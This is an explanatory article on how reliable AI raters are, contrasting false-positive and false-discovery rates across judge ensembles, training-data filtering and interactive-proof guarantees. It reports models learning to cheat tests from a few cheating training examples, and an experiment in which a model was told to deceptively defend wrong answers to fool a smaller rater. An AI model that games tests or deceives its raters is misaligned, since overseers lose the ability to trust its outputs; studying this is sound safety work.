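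Since more attempts don't lower the FDR for a question, a developer might ask for more verdicts on each answer instead. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated independent checks of the same answer, which can make a rater more reliable, from drawing new answers, which is only a way of searching. But the extra checks help only if they lower *f*/*h*, and they may not if the raters tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar replaced one verdict from a randomly chosen model judge with the majority of nine. On mathematics problems, *f* rose from 50.7% to 53.4% and *h* from 93.1% to 95.5%, so *f*/*h* got slightly worse. A third of the wrong answers had been approved by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, *f* fell by a quarter and *h* rose by 7%, so the extra verdicts lowered *f*/*h*.

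### Approved outputs as training data

Developers often train a model on rater-approved answers from that model or another one. The share of wrong examples in this data is the FDR of the answers they keep, which depends partly on how many they keep per question.

Suppose half of the questions are hard (*p* = 10%) and half are easy (*p* = 70%), with *f* = 10% and *h* = 100%. If developers draw equally many answers to every question and keep all the approved ones, 13% of the data is wrong. If they instead draw until they have one approved answer per question, 26% is wrong (the average of 47% for hard questions and 4% for easy ones). The first method has a lower error rate because it keeps far more answers to easy questions, and approved answers to those questions are mostly correct.

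Stroebl and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that weak models paired with imperfect raters can't produce data good enough to train competitive reasoning models. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result for a rater whose approvals were right only 25–39% of the time. The developers had no answer key, so they trained the model towards the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. Using the rater's verdicts as extra weight in that vote improved on plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the rater rejected made the results worse. With an FDR above 60%, most of the remaining answers were wrong.

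A low FDR doesn't make the data safe either, because some wrong examples affect the model more than others. An arithmetic slip counts the same in the FDR as a solution that cheats the tests, but it gives the model no method to repeat. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated the tests. Within 100 steps of further training on reward, two of the six had begun to cheat, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the data by real rather than apparent success removed the cheating that the models had learned from it.

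### Guarantees for false claims and for accepted ones

The difference between *f* and the FDR also matters for guarantees. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a language model to decide whether to accept its claim. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of accepting a false claim is at most a level δ chosen in advance. The bound holds for each false claim separately, whatever strategy the model uses. Computer scientists call this property soundness.

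The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random in each round, and checks it against the records. If there is a conflict, at least one of the *J* requirements fails, so each correctly performed check exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the model is. The organizer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it only after enough passed checks that a false claim would pass them all with probability at most δ.

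With 100 requirements, an organizer who performs 90% of checks correctly and wants δ = 5% needs more than 300 passed checks to get this protection.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with one by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), which limits the share of errors among the cases a system chooses to answer. It uses labelled examples to guarantee this limit, with high probability, for new cases from the same distribution. Applied to raters, this method limits the FDR, while soundness limits *f*.

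A low value of either the false-positive rate (*f*) or the false-discovery rate (FDR) does not guarantee a low value of the other. If only 1% of the claims people review are true, and they accept 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, 85% of the claims they accept are false. Raters who approve every output of a model with 90% accuracy have an FDR of 10% but an *f* of 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also report dialogues from a related study by Sedoc and colleagues (2026), in which one language model defended an answer and another decided whether to accept it. These dialogues did not follow the protocol with the guarantee, but both rates can be calculated from the published counts. Here, "accepted" means that the second model accepted the original answer unchanged. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

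| Model defending the answer, and rater | Questions | *f* | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3/8 = 37.5% | 3/112 = 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110/298 = 36.9% | 110/268 = 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7/47 = 14.9% | 7/108 = 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134/417 = 32.1% | 134/158 = 84.8% |

The first two rows have almost the same *f*, but their FDRs differ by a factor of 15, mainly because the first model answered 96% of its questions correctly and the second only 42%. The first *f* is based on eight wrong answers, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%. In the last row, the rater accepted 25.0% of the correct answers and 32.1% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no reason to trust an answer.

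To test the rater, Haiku 4.5, against deliberate deception, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these, and 9.1% when the instructions also described the rater as a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence. Both figures estimate *f* for one way of deceiving the rater. Soundness would require a limit on *f* that holds for every way, including any that a model might learn during later training.

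Such a limit would cap rater exploitation in advance, since no checkpoint could push *f* above δ. But it would depend on people checking reliably even when a model words its answers to make checking harder, and nobody has tested whether they can. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If a model can submit a new claim after each rejection, and each false claim has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%.
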